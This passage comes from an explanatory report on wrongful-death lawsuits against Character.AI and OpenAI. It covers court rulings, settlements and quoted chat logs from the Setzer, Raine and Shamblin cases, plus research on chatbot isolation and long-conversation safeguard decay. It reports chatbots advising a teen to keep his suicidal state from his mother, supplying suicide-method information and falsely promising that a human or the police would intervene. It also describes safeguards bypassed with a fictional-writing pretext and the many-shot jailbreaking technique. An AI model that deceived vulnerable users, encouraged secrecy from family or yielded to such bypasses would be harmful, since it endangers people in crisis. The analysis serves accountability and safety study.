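In May 2025, Conway ruled on whether the suit could go ahead, taking Garcia's allegations as true. She accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor invoke its customers' rights. But she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She reasoned that speech has to express something, and drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a social media case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool. Conway said she was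 "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at this stage.

On product liability she followed earlier cases that separate a medium from the ideas it carries. One court had refused to treat a video game as a product when a mother blamed its content for her son's killing. A Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when the plaintiff blamed the app itself for distracting a driver. Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way:

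| Allegations about the ideas expressed | Allegations about design |
| --- | --- |
| Sexual conversations | No check on users' ages |
| Characters' remarks about suicide | No way to report problems |
| | Characters with human mannerisms |
| | No way for users to exclude indecent content |

Conway let the product liability claims proceed only so far as they arose from the app's design. She added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but that link is itself only an allegation. She also let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that the company had released an app with a foreseeable risk that it could control. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

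Under Conway's approach, a character's "Uhm" counts as design, but "please do my sweet king" counts as an idea expressed in the app. Product liability could therefore apply to the choice to make Dany seem human but not to what Dany wrote, though the two are hard to separate in Sewell's case.

Lawyers on both sides of the speech question have read a lot into Conway's ruling. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's counsel, announced that chatbot outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway had only declined to decide that they were. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her analysis "cursory" and supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. The criticism is partly fair, since she spent little time on what users might lose if chatbot output had no protection, but she did not need to settle the question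 at this stage.

### The January 2026 settlement

Garcia's case never reached trial. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) describes a "mediated settlement in principle" covering suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The Peralta case is almost certainly among them, because the Social Media Victims Law Center had filed exactly four suits against the company besides Garcia's, in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI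 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The parties did not disclose the terms, including how much the companies paid and whether they promised to change anything. No court found that the app was defective, that the company had been negligent, or that either child would have lived if the app had been different. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the release of internal documents. Character.AI had reason to worry about costs. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

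The settlement also ended the best chance of getting better evidence. A trial might have made public the original versions of the edited replies, which Garcia had expected the company to hold, and company records that could presumably have shown how long each child's sessions lasted.

### The six features in both cases

The table uses "documented" and "alleged" as in the Belgian case, and counts reporters' reading of the logs as documentation.

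| Feature | Sewell Setzer | Juliana Peralta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Documented: a jealous romantic partner | Documented: a loyal friend |
| Memory | Alleged: Dany "seemed to remember him" | Unknown |
| Session length and frequency | Alleged: heavy use over ten months | Frequent use documented; session length unknown |
| Isolation before use | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Isolation during use | Alleged: stayed in his room, quit his team | Alleged: increasingly distant |
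| Discouraged from telling others | No such advice in the quoted chats | Contradicted: Hero suggested telling people |
| Access by minors | Documented | Documented |
| Visibility to others | Alleged to be lacking | Alleged to be lacking |
| Crisis handling | Documented: no crisis line | Documented: no crisis line |

Memory is the feature with the weakest evidence. Garcia (2025) told a Senate hearing that the company had programmed its chatbots with "a sophisticated memory" that built up a psychiatric profile of children. But her complaint does not describe what the app stored, and a character can seem to remember someone simply because earlier messages are still in its context window.

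The evidence on access is much firmer. Character.AI told The Washington Post that Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ when Juliana downloaded it, so she did not need a parent's approval. How Sewell got access is less clear. Garcia states that he got the app from the same store, but she dates his first use to April 2023, and the company launched its mobile app in May. He probably started on the website, where an app store's age rating would not have applied. Character.AI has since barred minors from open-ended chat.

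Both families had rules about devices, noticed that something was wrong, and turned to a therapist. Neither knew what their child was telling a character, and the app had no way of alerting them. Hero's advice to talk to people was good, but Juliana, who was 13 and suicidal, had to act on it alone.

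## Adam Raine: a homework assistant that became a confidant

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, at first used ChatGPT mostly for schoolwork. ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion app. Within months he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts, and on April 11, 2025, he died by suicide at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

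Most of the public evidence comes from the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in October, which quotes the chats at length. OpenAI objected in November, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the original complaint had included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and reported in December that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed. OpenAI does not call any quotation false in its statement. The quoted messages are therefore good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but weaker evidence of how it usually behaved.

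One passage supports OpenAI's point about context. The complaint's main account of the last conversation ends with ChatGPT telling Adam that he wanted to die because he was tired of being strong. A longer excerpt, much later in the complaint, shows that the reply continued with "before you lean into anything final" and asked him to talk. The shorter excerpt makes a mixed reply look like plain encouragement. The full reply was still inadequate, because Adam had just sent a photograph of his preparations and ChatGPT had answered his technical questions about them.

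No court has decided which side is right. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. The families were still suing OpenAI in San Francisco on December 1, 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

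### From schoolwork to suicidal thoughts

In September 2024 Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He also asked about universities and, in October, about California's rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he wanted to know why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but never sad. He wrote that his dog and grandmother had recently died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings further. His parents fault it for not suggesting a mental health professional, though many people would have given a similar first answer.

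In December Adam wrote that it calmed him to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'". His parents allege that from January it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources. They describe four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, all of which he reported to ChatGPT. It warned him after one attempt that he was in serious medical danger, but after another it reassured him that he was not an idiot, because he had made a plan and followed through.

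The Raines allege that Adam spent under an hour a day on ChatGPT in December and an average of 3.7 hours a day by March, often past two in the morning. They also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second number is less damning than it looks, because ChatGPT usually writes more than the person it is talking to, and the American hotline's full name, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, includes the word "suicide". Replies that referred Adam to the hotline could therefore have added to ChatGPT's total.

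The complaint is inconsistent about some other details. One passage describes more than 300 messages a day in his final weeks, while another puts the peak above 650. It also gives two dates, five days and one day before his death, for the conversation in which ChatGPT told him that he did not owe his parents survival and offered to help him write them a letter. OpenAI can check the timestamps, so a trial could settle these points quickly. The overall increase in use is easier to believe than any one figure, since the chats move from occasional homework questions to conversations in the middle of the night.

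### What ChatGPT told him about his family

Adam was already unhappy when he first confided in ChatGPT, but he lived with his parents and three siblings and felt close to his brother. In an early conversation about the meaning of life, he wrote, "I only take action and live for my family". Two things OpenAI had no part in were also separating him from people his age. He had lost his place on the school basketball team, and a chronic illness had worsened until he switched to online classes.

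In the chats, ChatGPT repeatedly presented itself as the one who understood Adam best. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". After his first attempt in March, Adam told ChatGPT that nobody else knew. It thanked him for his trust and wrote that it was heartbreaking to be the only one who carried that truth.

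Two days later he attempted suicide again. He asked whether anyone would notice the injury, and ChatGPT suggested how to hide it. He then tried to let his mother, Maria Raine, see it. When he reported that she had said nothing, ChatGPT called this proof that his pain was invisible to the one person who should be paying attention, and added, "You're not invisible to me." She may not have seen the mark. ChatGPT had no way of knowing, yet it confirmed a distressed teenager's guess about his mother.

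The clearest exchange came on March 27, after a third suicide attempt. Adam described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT replied that "it's okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up to your mom". A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

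ChatGPT then offered to help him think about who might be safest to talk to in real life. A good counsellor might do something similar with a teenager who is afraid of a parent, but one who knew that Adam had reported three attempts in six days would have involved another adult. ChatGPT instead gave him the option of keeping it "just here, just us".

Adam had a parent in the same house, had tried to get her attention, and was considering another way to do it when ChatGPT advised him against it. This is different from being lonely before use or withdrawing during it. Nobody can know whether he would have followed through, or whether his family could then have kept him safe. Still, this is stronger evidence of influence than anything about isolation in the Belgian case or the Character.AI cases, where Hero, the character Juliana Peralta confided in, had suggested that she tell people how she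 felt.

### Hundreds of flags and no alert

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. By their count, the software scored 181 messages above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

OpenAI may not have had these scores at the time. The Raines say the company's systems scored every message in real time, but they don't explain how they obtained the results. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run the saved chats through it after Adam's death. If so, the scores show what the software could detect, but OpenAI's internal records would be needed to establish whether any person or automated system at the company was monitoring the chats.

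The scores show why it matters how a company handles flags over time. A single message that scores 55% could be a song lyric or a question for health class, but 181 such messages from one user, more frequent each month, are hard to explain that way. OpenAI could have set a threshold for each user as well as each message, for example by sending an account to a human reviewer after the tenth high score.

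The software made the opposite error with the last photograph Adam sent, which his parents say it scored at 0% for self-harm. The picture may have looked harmless in isolation, but its meaning was obvious after months of conversation, and ChatGPT's reply correctly identified what he was asking. One part of the product therefore detected the danger while another rated it at zero, and neither had a way to bring in a person.

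ChatGPT's cross-conversation memory might have helped. The Raines allege it had stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The feature was on by default, and he left it on. But OpenAI had built it to tailor replies and had not yet created its "safety summaries".

By both sides' accounts, ChatGPT suggested that Adam get help and kept talking with him. His parents allege that it never ended a conversation and that the company never intervened. They contrast this with OpenAI's handling of copyright. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported from the original complaint that the company was already blocking requests for protected material. The comparison works well for information about suicide methods, which ChatGPT could have refused as firmly as it refuses song lyrics. It works less well for ending conversations,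 because in the family's example ChatGPT declined to make an image of a public figure and then asked if it could help with anything else.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that people in crisis find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT to keep talking to them while pointing them to resources such as helplines. Saltz and Leibowicz's primer on suicide prevention raises the same concern. This is a good reason to continue the conversation, but it doesn't explain why nobody was told, since a product can keep talking to a suicidal teenager and also alert an adult. OpenAI added a way to notify parents only after the lawsuit.

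### The company's written rules

The Raines trace these failures to changes in OpenAI's instructions for its models. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse certain kinds of content. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec. Its section on mental health instructed the assistant to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. It also stated that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

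The family overstates the old rule when it argues that OpenAI thereby removed a ban on any discussion of suicide. The 2022 text it quotes covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which would not obviously include a teenager writing that he feels hopeless. The February 2025 version still prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

ChatGPT was following OpenAI's policy when it stayed in the conversation, but it broke that policy when it gave Adam information about methods and advised him not to confide in his mother. Staying in the conversation was a decision about the deployment setting, while the violations look more like a failure of the model, perhaps made worse because safeguards weaken in long conversations. His parents reply that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

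They also point out that Adam's use rose sharply after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing is weak evidence because he was becoming more suicidal over the same weeks, which could explain the increase on its own. The rulebook's publication date also doesn't show when the model behind ChatGPT began to behave differently.

### OpenAI's defence

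OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but told the court that a full reading of his chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its main evidence is that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". heise online's *OpenAI: Suicide assistance is misuse of ChatGPT* reports that this count covers more than nine months of use, while the complaint describes about seven. Both periods could be right, because the complaint dates his regular use to September 2024 and he may have tried ChatGPT earlier.

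The count is probably accurate, because OpenAI has the full logs and the plaintiffs can check them. The complaint also concedes that ChatGPT answered several of Adam's most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to reach out. The simplest case against OpenAI, that the chatbot ignored a suicidal boy or only pushed him toward death, is therefore wrong.

But the number of referrals is a poor measure of their quality. If it is close to 100, and each referral answered a different flagged message, then almost three-quarters of the 377 flagged messages received none. OpenAI also counts referrals to hotlines and to trusted people together. A breakdown would be more useful, since one specific suggestion that he keep something from his mother could easily matter more than many standard messages about a hotline. All of the referrals left it to Adam to act, as Hero's advice had left it to Juliana.

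OpenAI's second argument is that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, with recurring suicidal thoughts among other risk factors. The complaint supports this too. The day before he died, Adam wrote, "I've been suicidal since I was like 11". This is the company's best argument on causation, because it means that ChatGPT did not create his suicidal thoughts and that he might have died without it. But ChatGPT could still have contributed, since what a person hears in a crisis may matter even if they have had suicidal thoughts for years. All four attempts in the complaint came after he had been confiding in ChatGPT for months. They could reflect its influence or an illness that was getting worse anyway, and the chats aren't enough to tell which.

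OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform and a website. If that is true, ChatGPT's refusal to discuss methods might have changed little. That would be a reason to put less weight on the information ChatGPT gave him, but not on its advice about his mother, which he was unlikely to find on a website.

The company further argues that Adam repeatedly asked people in his life for help and felt ignored. Claims Journal (2025) quotes the filing as saying that he described these "cries for help" to ChatGPT himself. He may have been sincere but wrong about what the people around him noticed. His attempt to show his mother the injury could be one of these occasions, and in that case the chatbot's reply made things worse by treating her silence as proof that she did not see his pain. The argument also partly supports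 the family, because an alert would have been more useful if the people around Adam were missing his signals.

Finally, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to its filing as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and had users agree that "you will not rely on output as a sole source of truth". OpenAI adds that Adam got around its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first offered crisis resources instead of answering, then answered when he claimed to be writing about a character.

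The Raines respond that ChatGPT had suggested this excuse earlier, by offering to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family has the stronger argument here. OpenAI had written rules about self-harm since 2022, so it had plainly foreseen that people would raise the subject. The safeguard's design also let a 16-year-old get past it with one sentence. The breach of terms might still limit what OpenAI legally owes. But the family's design claim rests on what an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains, and few customers would expect a clause in the terms of use to protect a suicidal child.

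Together, OpenAI's arguments weaken the claim that Adam would be alive without ChatGPT, but they do much less to answer the narrower charge that the product discouraged him from telling his mother and had no way to alert anyone itself.

### Does using a chatbot isolate people?

The Raines also claim more broadly that ChatGPT's design replaces human relationships. Researchers can test this on people who are not in crisis by randomly assigning some of them to use a chatbot. Without random assignment, comparing heavy and light users can't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first, because lonely people may seek out chatbots.

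*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a large trial of this kind, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

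None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People often cite this correlation in arguments about chatbots and loneliness, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot.

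*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) fills that gap on a smaller scale. It assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. On average, Replika made no significant difference to their social lives. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, but this is again a correlation, because people's perceptions of a chatbot can't be randomly assigned.

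In an earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. But the control group's loneliness also fell, so the chatbot did not cause all of the improvement. The analysis left out anyone who did not complete all seven days, which may have removed people who got little from the sessions. People could also feel better right after a chat and still see less of other people over several months.

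The randomised evidence gives little support to the idea that ordinary chatbot use isolates the average person, but it is much less informative about someone like Adam. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged a little over 300 messages in four weeks. Adam's parents allege that he sent that many in a single day. Researchers could not ethically assign a suicidal teenager to use a chatbot for nearly four hours a day, so they will have to rely on observational data and cases like his to study use at that level.

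The three experiments also didn't test the effect of a chatbot telling someone to keep a secret from their family. That advice could seriously harm the few users who are deciding whether to ask for help, even if the chatbot leaves most users' friendships intact.

### The six features in this case

The six features take up nine rows. Isolation has three rows, and the feature that combines access by minors with visibility to others has two. As before, messages quoted from the chats count as documented.

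| Feature | Judgement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Documented | No assigned character, but ChatGPT called itself his friend |
| Memory | Alleged | On by default; had stored his age and his reliance on ChatGPT |
| Session length and frequency | Alleged | Average of 3.7 hours a day by March, often late at night |
| Isolation before use | Unclear | Reported loneliness within months of starting, but also close family ties |
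| Isolation during use | Alleged | Pulled away from family; illness and online classes may also explain it |
| Discouraged from telling others | Documented | Advised not to open up to his mother |
| Access by minors | Documented | He was 16 |
| Visibility to others | Alleged to be lacking | His parents found the chats after his death |
| Crisis handling | Partly documented | Repeated referrals to help; the lack of any alert is alleged |

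The persona differs most from the earlier cases. ChatGPT's ordinary manner, with its "I'm here for you" and its memory of earlier conversations, was enough for Adam to treat it as a confidant, without a scripted character or fictional scene. A company therefore can't avoid this risk just by declining to sell companion chatbots.

According to the Raines, ChatGPT's stored memory also recorded that Adam was 16. If they are right, the product used his age to personalise his conversations but gave him no more protection than an adult. OpenAI's defenders could fairly say that in early 2025 the company had no reliable way to identify teenagers among hundreds of millions of users, but in this case it would already have had his age on record.

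## Zane Shamblin and the November 2025 lawsuits: very long sessions

On November 6, 2025, families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Fortune (2025) reported that they concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The other three allege delusions and other psychological harm. The plaintiffs in all seven suits blame GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. The best documented suit concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas who died on July 25, 2025, after talking to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours that night.

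His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, attached a transcript of that conversation to their complaint, the Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Outsiders can therefore check accounts of his last night against a timestamped log, which isn't possible in the earlier cases. For the months before that night, the complaint contains only passages that the family's lawyers chose, though Deseret News (2025) notes that CNN reviewed several thousand pages of his messages. OpenAI told CNN that this was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was reviewing the filings.

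### From coursework to most of the day

Zane studied computer science at Texas A&M University on a full scholarship. He first used ChatGPT in October 2023, for a problem about searching a game tree. When he asked ChatGPT that November how it was going, it answered that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he had been putting off finding a therapist, and it encouraged him to see one.

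By December 2024 Zane was calling ChatGPT "Byte", and it greeted him with "yo wassup melon man". His parents blame the change on GPT-4o's humanlike design and on its memory feature, which was on by default. His own slang probably contributed too, since language models tend to match a user's writing style. Nobody wrote this persona in advance, as a Character.AI creator would.

His mental health worsened over the same period. He had considered suicide once in high school, and told his parents about it in August 2023. In December 2024 a doctor prescribed antidepressants. He finished a master's degree in May 2025 but had not applied for jobs, and he hid this from his family.

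On June 2 Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. That conversation lasted almost four hours, and ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline twice. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. On June 9 he felt guilty for not texting his mother on her birthday, and ChatGPT replied that he didn't "owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'".

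By mid-June he was ignoring everyone, and his parents could see that his phone had not left his apartment for days. They asked the police to check on him. Officers broke down the door on June 17 and found him at his computer, wearing headphones. He told his parents on the phone that he hadn't done anything dumb, and that was the last time they heard his voice. ChatGPT called the police visit "violating". Four days later, when he didn't answer a call from his father, it described this as a "power move".

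Zane was already avoiding his family because he was ashamed about the jobs, and ChatGPT then gave him reasons to continue. On July 4 it offered to help him write a short message to let his family know he was alive, but it also described his isolation as "a lifeboat". Unlike Adam Raine's parents, Zane's parents knew something was badly wrong and sent someone to the door. They didn't know what he was telling ChatGPT, and presumably the police didn't either.

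The Lanier Law Firm complaint quotes a July message in which he put his daily AI use at "11 am to 3 am". That would be sixteen hours, but it is his own estimate and includes other AI products.

### The last session

The final conversation, automatically titled "Casual Conversation", began at about 11:35 p.m. on July 24. Zane was alone in a parked car. He told ChatGPT that he had written a note and intended to die once he had finished his drinks. ChatGPT offered to stay with him.

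For much of the night, Shamblin and ChatGPT played a kind of bingo in which each square was a question about his life. One question was what a candle lit in his memory would smell like. ChatGPT usually ended its replies by offering another square or asking if he was ready. At about two in the morning he asked why he was stalling, and it answered that he wasn't. At another point it wrote, "I'm not here to stop you," according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

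The game may have delayed his death. Crisis counsellors also try to keep a person talking while they get help, but ChatGPT used the time to help him say goodbye. At 3:14 a.m. he described a night in high school when he had wanted to die and his cat, Holly, had given him a reason to live by lying down beside him. He said she "kept me wanted". Two minutes later he said he hoped to meet Holly again, and ChatGPT promised that she was waiting for him. Eliza and the Daenerys character had offered similar reunions.

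The transcript doesn't support every claim the family's lawyers make about it. They write that Zane mentioned his brother's graduation to try to talk himself out of suicide. In the log, he mentions it in passing after emailing his brother a computer password, and it reads more like part of a farewell. Either way, ChatGPT's answer that missing the graduation "ain't failure. it's just timing" was terrible. The complaint also refers once to "minor users like Zane", which looks like wording from another suit.

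At 3:54 and 3:59 a.m., Zane wrote that he was about to die, and ChatGPT replied both times with an affectionate goodbye. When he wrote again at 4:08, more explicitly, it answered, "i'm letting a human take over from here". Twenty-two seconds later it repeated this and added the number of the 988 crisis line, the first hotline number in a session that had begun about four and a half hours earlier. In the next ninety seconds it told him three more times that a human would take over. At 4:11 it returned to the voice of Byte and told him to "rest easy".

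No human took over, because ChatGPT had no such function. Zane already knew this, so he had no reason to believe the one reply that might have interrupted him on his last night. ChatGPT had sent him the same message in early July, and when he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically "when stuff gets real heavy".

The model probably wrote the message itself, although the family's lawyers call it a broken pop-up. The message is in the same lowercase as the rest of the chat, and its punctuation changes from one appearance to the next, whereas a fixed notice would look identical every time. If so, the model promised a service that OpenAI did not provide. That would be a model-level failure, though it did so much damage partly because the product had nobody to transfer Shamblin to.

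His last seven messages are nearly identical. He may have been editing and resending one message, which ChatGPT allows. He seems to have done this at 3:35, when he resent a question about a song with the band's name spelled out. When a user edits a message, the model no longer receives the exchanges that followed the original. If he did this with the last seven messages, the model never received its own earlier warnings, and its last reply was a new answer to almost the same words it had answered with a goodbye at 3:59. In that case, a few words, or chance, determined whether Zane got a crisis line or encouragement. OpenAI's software could still have counted five alarms from one account in two minutes.

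| Feature | Judgement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Documented | An affectionate friend called Byte, with no script |
| Memory | Documented | Recalled an earlier dark conversation at the start of the last session |
| Session length and frequency | Documented for single sessions | Over four and a half hours on the last night; almost four on June 2 |
| Isolation before use | Not alleged | Close to his family and friends in 2023 |
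| Isolation during use | Documented | He described ignoring calls and texts |
| Discouraged from telling others | Partly documented | Praised for ignoring his father; no quoted advice to hide suicidal thoughts |
| Access by minors | Absent | He was 23 |
| Visibility to others | Alleged to be lacking | His mother found the chats after resetting his password |
| Crisis handling | Documented | One hotline number in the last session, and false promises of a human |

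### Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti

Amaurie Lacey, 17, was the only minor among the seven. His father, Cedric Lacey, alleges that Amaurie turned to ChatGPT for help and that it gave him information about a method of suicide. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times, in *Lawsuits Blame ChatGPT for Suicides and Harmful Delusions* (2025), that Amaurie had discussed suicide with it for a month. He and Adam Raine were close in age, used the same model, and died before OpenAI offered parents any alerts. A second such case makes it harder to treat Adam's as a freak event, but much less of Amaurie's log is public, so nobody outside the lawsuit can yet compare how ChatGPT answered them.

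Joshua Enneking's case involves another promise of human help. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, an account by his mother's lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT had told him it would report a chat to the police if he described an imminent plan in detail. On the day he died in August 2025, he spent hours giving it those details, and nobody came. The lawyers call this a cry for help, which is plausible, though he may also have been checking that nobody would stop him. OpenAI had human reviewers for threats against other people, so the lawyers' claim that there was no human review system is too broad. But its policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, so ChatGPT had described the opposite of the company's practice. Joshua was almost certainly 26. The lawyers' memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also gives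 his age as 32, but it gives the same age for another plaintiff, Hannah Madden, so this looks like a copying error.

Joe Ceccanti, 48, from Oregon, had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. His wife, Kate Fox, told The New York Times that in April 2025 he became convinced it was sentient and began using it compulsively. He had a psychotic break in June, was hospitalized twice, and died in August. Fox's suit alleges that he went back to ChatGPT after treatment. A psychotic illness could explain both the belief and the compulsive use, so the order of events doesn't show what ChatGPT caused. The return still matters for product design, because a hospital stay interrupts the conversations without deleting them. Patients who come home can reopen the same chat or start a new one with the same stored memories, and unless they mention the hospital, ChatGPT has no information that would change how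 it responds.

### Why safe behaviour can weaken

Safeguard decay follows from how a language model writes. It generates each word based on all the text it has received, which at the start of a conversation is mostly the company's instructions. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and each exchange adds 200, they make up 83% of the text after the first exchange and less than 5% after the hundredth. Companies train models to give instructions extra weight, so the instructions' influence does not shrink in proportion, but a growing amount of other text also affects what the model writes.

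Most of that material makes the model more likely to keep going along with the user. The user's messages establish a framing, for example that the decision to die is already made and a good friend would keep him company. The model's own replies then become examples for it to continue, much like the sample dialogue in a Character.AI definition. After a hundred jokes and declarations of love, the model is unlikely to produce a sober referral to a hotline. Each small concession also makes a larger one less of a departure from earlier replies. And if the conversation outgrows the context window, the software may drop the early messages in which the model was still cautious.

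*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), by Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, showed the effect of such examples directly by filling a model's context with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then asking a new one. Five dialogues did not change the model's behaviour, but 256 reliably did. Unlike Zane's conversations, these were deliberate attacks, but a model continues a pattern whether or not anyone intended to create it.

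On August 26, 2025, a month after Zane died, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Bloomberg Law noted that the Raines sued the same day.

Zane's last session nearly reversed the order in OpenAI's example, where ChatGPT offered a hotline first and failed later. ChatGPT offered him no hotline when he first disclosed his plan, and gave one only at the end, when his messages were most explicit. So the session's length alone can't explain its replies that night. The safeguards may have weakened over the preceding months, as Byte's manner became established and memory carried parts of it into new chats. Or the model may have been too agreeable from the first message. GPT-4o was known for flattery, and in June it had already praised him for ignoring his family.

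### What the tests measured

To find out whether a long conversation itself weakens a chatbot's safeguards, a tester has to send the same message early in one conversation and late in another. Worse replies late in real chats aren't enough evidence, because people in a crisis often write more desperate messages as the night goes on.

For a long time, developers and researchers mostly tested chatbots on single messages. In its complaint, the Lanier Law Firm infers from OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation that the company had tested GPT-4o this way, and that GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions. GPT-5's tests used several rounds of conversation. If the inference is right, OpenAI could learn almost nothing from GPT-4o's perfect score about how it would behave in sessions as long as Zane's. Academic work had the same gap. A 2025 study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide,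 described by Fortune, acknowledged that it had not tested any back-and-forth conversation.

OpenAI has since reported better results. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, on scenarios the company chose because models were likely to fail them. In 2026 OpenAI reported the 50% improvement in long high-risk conversations that came with its safety summaries. The company ran these tests itself and used its own definition of a safe reply. The October post also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, so a failure rate of even 1% among them would affect 12,000 people a week.

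Independent researchers have tested multi-turn conversations, but mostly short ones. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios in which a simulated user becomes increasingly delusional over 12 messages. Some scenarios lead toward self-harm or other danger. The models offered a safety intervention in only about 37% of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations (40%) they never offered any. They did worse when the user only hinted at the danger.

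This is good evidence that the leading models of 2025 often missed a crisis that built up gradually, but weak evidence for decay, because the later messages in each scenario were also more dangerous. Twelve messages is also a tiny fraction of the number Zane exchanged with ChatGPT, and several generations of models have come out since. The test of companion chatbots with the bereaved user ran a little longer, at 20 turns, but has the same limitation. An outside test that resembled Zane's case would need hundreds of messages, a persona formed over weeks, and memory switched on.

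### One night, all day, or for months

People describe all four cases as long use, which can mean a single long session, many hours a day, or months of use.

| Person | One long session | Many hours a day | Weeks or months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
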